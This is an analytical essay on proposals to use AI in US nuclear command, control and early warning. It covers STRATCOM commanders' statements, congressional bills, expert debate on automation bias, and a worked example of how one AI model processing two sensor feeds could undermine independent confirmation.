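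Cotton wrote that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans." He then repeated the 2022 commitment almost word for word, including "informing and executing." The Biden administration had written that commitment, and Cotton kept to it two months into Donald Trump's second term. It was also broader than the commitment in his October speech, which mentioned only decisions.

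On the same pages of the statement, Cotton wanted AI for cybersecurity, to improve awareness of what was happening on the NC3 networks and speed up the response. Gebara had explained on the March panel why this could matter beyond routine network defense. During the Cold War, only the Soviet Union could have attacked American nuclear communications, and Washington would have treated that as an attack on its nuclear forces. Now several countries might be able to do it, and the United States might not learn which one in time. If a model bought for cybersecurity flagged an intrusion and identified a likely attacker, its output could inform a nuclear decision by influencing advice on whether to retaliate, and against whom.

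*To Receive Testimony on United States Strategic Command* (2025), the committee's transcript, dates the hearing March 26. STRATCOM's page is dated March 27, which may be when the command posted it. No senator asked about AI in the open session, and Cotton did not bring it up (STRATCOM's *SASC Fiscal Year 2026 U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Space Command Posture* (2025)). The senators asked about bombers, a new sea-launched cruise missile, missile defense and the government's possible sale of radio frequencies that the military uses.

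On that last subject, Cotton said that losing the lower frequencies would weaken early detection, which "takes away decision space," or the time leaders have to decide. His remark helps in weighing the case for AI, because earlier radar detection also gives the president more time, without software that judges or recommends anything. The subcommittee then went into a closed session, where senators may have asked about AI.

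## Congress, critics and Correll on human control, 2023 to 2026

In April 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred the use of federal funds to have an autonomous system launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for a launch, without "meaningful human control." It did not become law.

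A spending ban of this kind would have been binding, but it would not have applied to most of what the commanders have discussed. Software could still have classified a warning as genuine and recommended a response. The clause on targets might have covered a planning tool, but only one that chose the targets itself.

Section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025 became law in December 2024. It states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. It sets no penalty and withholds no money. It doesn't cover the advice that precedes a decision, so it is narrower than the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promises human control over both "informing and executing" decisions. But the review's promise has weaker legal footing, because a new administration can replace a posture review without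 asking Congress, while only Congress can repeal a statute.

An older law, the defense act for fiscal 2022, may do more for the quality of human judgment. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Consider the Nomination of* (2025), the transcript of Correll's confirmation hearing, Senator Jack Reed pointed out that nuclear systems depend on people working with complex hardware under extreme stress. He said the act requires high-level exercises in such conditions, and he asked Correll to keep them realistic. Officials could use such an exercise to test whether participants catch a wrong answer from a trusted program, though Reed did not ask for this.

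### Promises to other countries

American promises abroad also vary in whether they cover advice. Shanahan points out that a 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France promised human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but did not mention AI. The State Department used similar wording in the first draft of its declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

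The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, two analysts who had argued for such an agreement, call it "a valuable first step" in their 2026 update for War on the Rocks.

### False confidence

Shanahan, who had rejected AI for nuclear command and control in 2019, wrote in September 2025 that automated launch is well understood and relatively easy to forbid. He worried more about "false confidence in the information" that leaders use, which can come from errors that spread between systems and from automation bias. An adversary can add to the confusion with faked video of a leader or disinformation designed to distort the signs analysts watch for.

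This is close to what Cotton had called indirect integration, but Shanahan included more systems, such as image-recognition models from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program that began in 2017, and language models that staff use to frame a problem or analyze a mission. He also accepted that AI could make early warning more consistent and help verify arms control agreements. He wanted studies of every system involved in nuclear decisions, but warned that no simulation can capture the whole network in a real crisis and that exercises are crucial but also insufficient.

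Shanahan thought the language models of 2025 too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, disagrees about using them for advice, and in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) he wants the Pentagon to use them to understand escalation pathways, or how one side's move might provoke the other's. Language models improved a great deal in the year between the two articles, which strengthens Peters's case. But forecasts of nuclear escalation are hard to score because there are so few real cases to compare them with, so a more capable model may just give a more persuasive answer that is equally hard to check.

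At a minimum, Shanahan wanted officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would take little effort and would probably be worthwhile. It would miss some uses, because an analyst may rely on a report without knowing that someone used a language model to help write it.

### Mineiro and Scharre

CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025) is the transcript of a January 2025 debate over whether the United States should rely more on AI to improve decision-making in NC3. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who runs Tanagra Enterprises, argued in favor, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued against.

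Mineiro would allow AI almost everywhere except in the automated release of weapons "with humans not on the loop." She said several times that the response must remain a human judgment, so she probably did not mean to permit a system that launches by itself while a person watches, although her wording literally allows it. She pointed out that AI already helps to design the network's chips and to process its images and signals. If software can classify an incoming missile and work out its path sooner, the president has more of the 25 to 30 minutes to think about the consequences. She did not want generative AI to help write the response.

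Scharre answered that people can be in the loop and still not be in control. In 2003 the Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. Human operators were nominally in charge, but they did not understand how a highly automated system would behave in conditions new to it. Patriot crews have much less time than a missile attack conference, and fewer people to consult. But a president with less than ten minutes would not be much better placed if everyone on the line gave the same conclusion because they had all got it from the same software.

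The two agreed that nuclear weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, and that nobody must ever be able to use them otherwise. Scharre said no AI could meet that standard, and that a system might be right 80 or 90 percent of the time. Those figures are out of date because models are far better now. His point about the lack of real training data, which Horowitz had also made in 2019, holds up better. A system could perform well for years in peacetime, and its operators could come to trust it, but it could then fail in the situation it was bought for.

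Scharre accepted AI for simple, repeatable tasks that engineers can test in peacetime, such as landing a plane. Some missile warning work fits that description. General Stephen Whiting, then head of US Space Command, told senators in March 2026 that the United States detects any launch anywhere in the world in near real time (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command*, 2026). Engineers therefore have a steady supply of data on real rocket plumes and flight paths, but they have no recordings of several hundred missiles rising at once while an enemy jams the radars and attacks the satellites. AI looks well suited to recognizing and tracking a single missile, but much less suited to judging a large, confused attack.

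Correll's own evidence supports Scharre here. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he wrote that the Pentagon lacked adequate simulation to test electronic warfare and that simulated training cannot fully capture the "fog, friction, and realism" of war.

Chris Andrews, a fellow at the National Defense University, replied that people had caused many of the nuclear accidents on Scharre's list. In 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without noticing. Andrews argued that an automatic reminder would have helped. Scharre agreed that it might, but he objected to systems so complex that their operators cannot understand them. He said nuclear command cannot learn the way self-driving cars did, by operating on real roads and having accidents along the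 way.

When an audience member asked how to counter automation bias under time pressure, Mineiro had no easy answer and called for more research. She said that responsibility always comes back to the person who decides. The moderator, Heather Williams, then asked whether anyone could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to the president's understanding of events and something went wrong. "No. You would not," Mineiro said.

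This was a large concession, because Cotton's promise to the Senate two months later was based partly on human accountability. A president is accountable for ordering a strike on bad information, but that does not help anyone find the bad information beforehand.

### Two sensors and one model

An example with invented numbers shows how AI could weaken a warning even when a person still makes the decision. Suppose the warning network examines 100 million events, including rocket launches, fires and glints of sunlight, and that 1,000 of them, or 1 in 100,000, are real attacks. These totals are unrealistically large to keep the arithmetic simple.

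The first sensor catches 99 percent of attacks, or 990 of them. It also gives a false alarm for 0.1 percent of harmless events, or about 100,000 of them. A single alarm therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being real.

A second sensor, with the same rates but independent errors, then checks each alarm. It confirms about 980 of the real attacks and about 100 of the false alarms. When both sensors signal an attack, the chance that it is real is 980 in 1,080, or about 91 percent. This benefit of dual phenomenology depends on the two sensors' errors being independent.

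If one AI model processes both feeds and makes the same mistake on both in 1 of every 100 false alarms, it adds about 1,000 shared errors to the 100 coincidences. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real then falls to about 47 percent. If the model repeats half of its false alarms, the chance is about 2 percent, so the second sensor adds almost nothing.

Greater accuracy may not make up for this. If the model produced only a tenth as many false alarms on each feed but still repeated half of them on the other, a confirmed alarm would be real about 16 percent of the time, well above 2 percent but still far below 91 percent. The officer on duty would see two sensors in agreement in every case.

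Officers also use context. An alarm during a war is more credible than one in peacetime, and Petrov doubted his partly because a surprise attack with only five missiles made no sense. But context is a weaker safeguard if the same model also wrote the intelligence summary. A network could use AI on one feed and separate, fixed-rule software on the other, so that an error in the model would not affect both.

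An auditor could find out fairly easily whether any one model handles both feeds. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, calls a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he wants military officials to report regularly on AI in nuclear operations and independent auditors to check their safeguards. He also proposes talks among nuclear powers on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps toward nuclear escalation, and he urged Trump and Xi to open talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems at their September 2026 summit in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes that STRATCOM and several other offices write a common method for judging the risks, with stricter oversight where a failure could cause escalation.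 Secrecy would complicate an outside audit but not rule it out, since auditors can hold clearances and Congress can hear results in closed session.

### Correll before and after confirmation

Like Cotton in 2022, Correll answered eleven written questions on NC3 before his confirmation without mentioning AI. He mentioned it in two other answers. In one, he said STRATCOM was building an "AI-ready" tool to give forces a fuller picture of radio and radar activity. In the other, he said he wanted senior leaders who understood the "advantages and limitations" of technologies such as AI. The second answer is more useful for nuclear decisions, because a commander who knows how a tool tends to fail is more likely to question it.

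Some of Correll's other answers affect the case for AI, though he didn't mention it in them. He agreed that the president should have sole authority over nuclear use, and he opposed lowering the alert level of land-based missiles. Keeping those missiles on alert would preserve the president's option to launch before an attack lands, which is STRATCOM's reason for wanting faster advice.

The senators' questions also revealed a limit on what Correll controls. Space Command has taken over the warning sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that combines the sensors' data. STRATCOM remains responsible for the integrity of the warning system as a whole, and Correll promised to oversee its certification and end-to-end testing. If AI ever merges satellite and radar data, Space Command officers will probably operate it. STRATCOM's main check on the software would then be the certification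 and testing that Correll oversees.

When Correll took command in December 2025, he spoke of using "data advantage, for decision advantage, for warfighting advantage," which Air & Space Forces Magazine described as a continuation of Cotton's push. In the open session of the Senate hearing in March 2026, nobody asked him about AI and he did not raise it. He told Senator Deb Fischer that STRATCOM had developed an "analytic model" of threats to NC3, but described it as a guide to future investment, not a tool for a crisis. He also said the command uses a facility linked to the University of Nebraska to look at smaller companies' technology for NC3.

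He said more later that year at STRATCOM's 2026 Deterrence Symposium, where he listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the tasks of a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernization, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. He listed NC3 separately, so the remark does not show that he meant AI inside the nuclear network.

### The Tampa speech

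Correll gave his fullest account in Tampa in August 2026, at the annual intelligence conference where Cotton had spoken in 2024. He said AI would help humans make key decisions but not replace them. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that he described decision-support tools and wargaming systems that quickly model missions for leaders. AI could also flag signs of change long before a human analyst would see them, giving leaders earlier warning.

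Correll's basic promise is the same as Cotton's. The phrase "key decisions," which might sound narrower than Cotton's "never," is the reporter's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence of a difference. Correll himself said that AI should develop in a way that "preserves human judgment and reduces the risks of miscalculation." Preserving judgment is arguably a higher standard than keeping a person in the loop, because that person could approve everything without exercising judgment. Correll did not explain how STRATCOM would measure whether judgment had been preserved.

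Correll put more weight than Cotton on competition. He said the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly, for tasks that include sensing, planning and command and control, would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage." Cotton had said that AI superiority would strengthen deterrence, but a possibly existential advantage gives a commander a stronger reason to hurry. Although Correll specified responsible use, careful testing takes time, and a country that believes it is in such a race will be tempted to cut testing short.

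Correll also talked about adversaries who use deepfakes, influence campaigns and tampered hardware or software to corrupt information and so distort or delay decisions. In his 2024 speech, Cotton had asked for research into ways AI might go wrong by itself. Correll's point was that someone may also be trying to make it go wrong, which strengthens the case for keeping sources separate.

The wargaming systems are the most specific addition. Planners could use them months ahead to see how a strike option might be misread, with time to question the result. In a crisis, the same program would predict a foreign leader's next move from past games and assumptions, and officers might have only minutes to question the prediction. It is unclear from the published account which use Correll had in mind.

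He admitted that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use, much as Cotton had said two years earlier. He wanted to turn demonstrations of new tools in general into capabilities that "a commander refuses to deploy without." That is a sensible test of whether a tool is useful, but a commander who refuses to work without software that advises on nuclear weapons may also find its advice hard to overrule.
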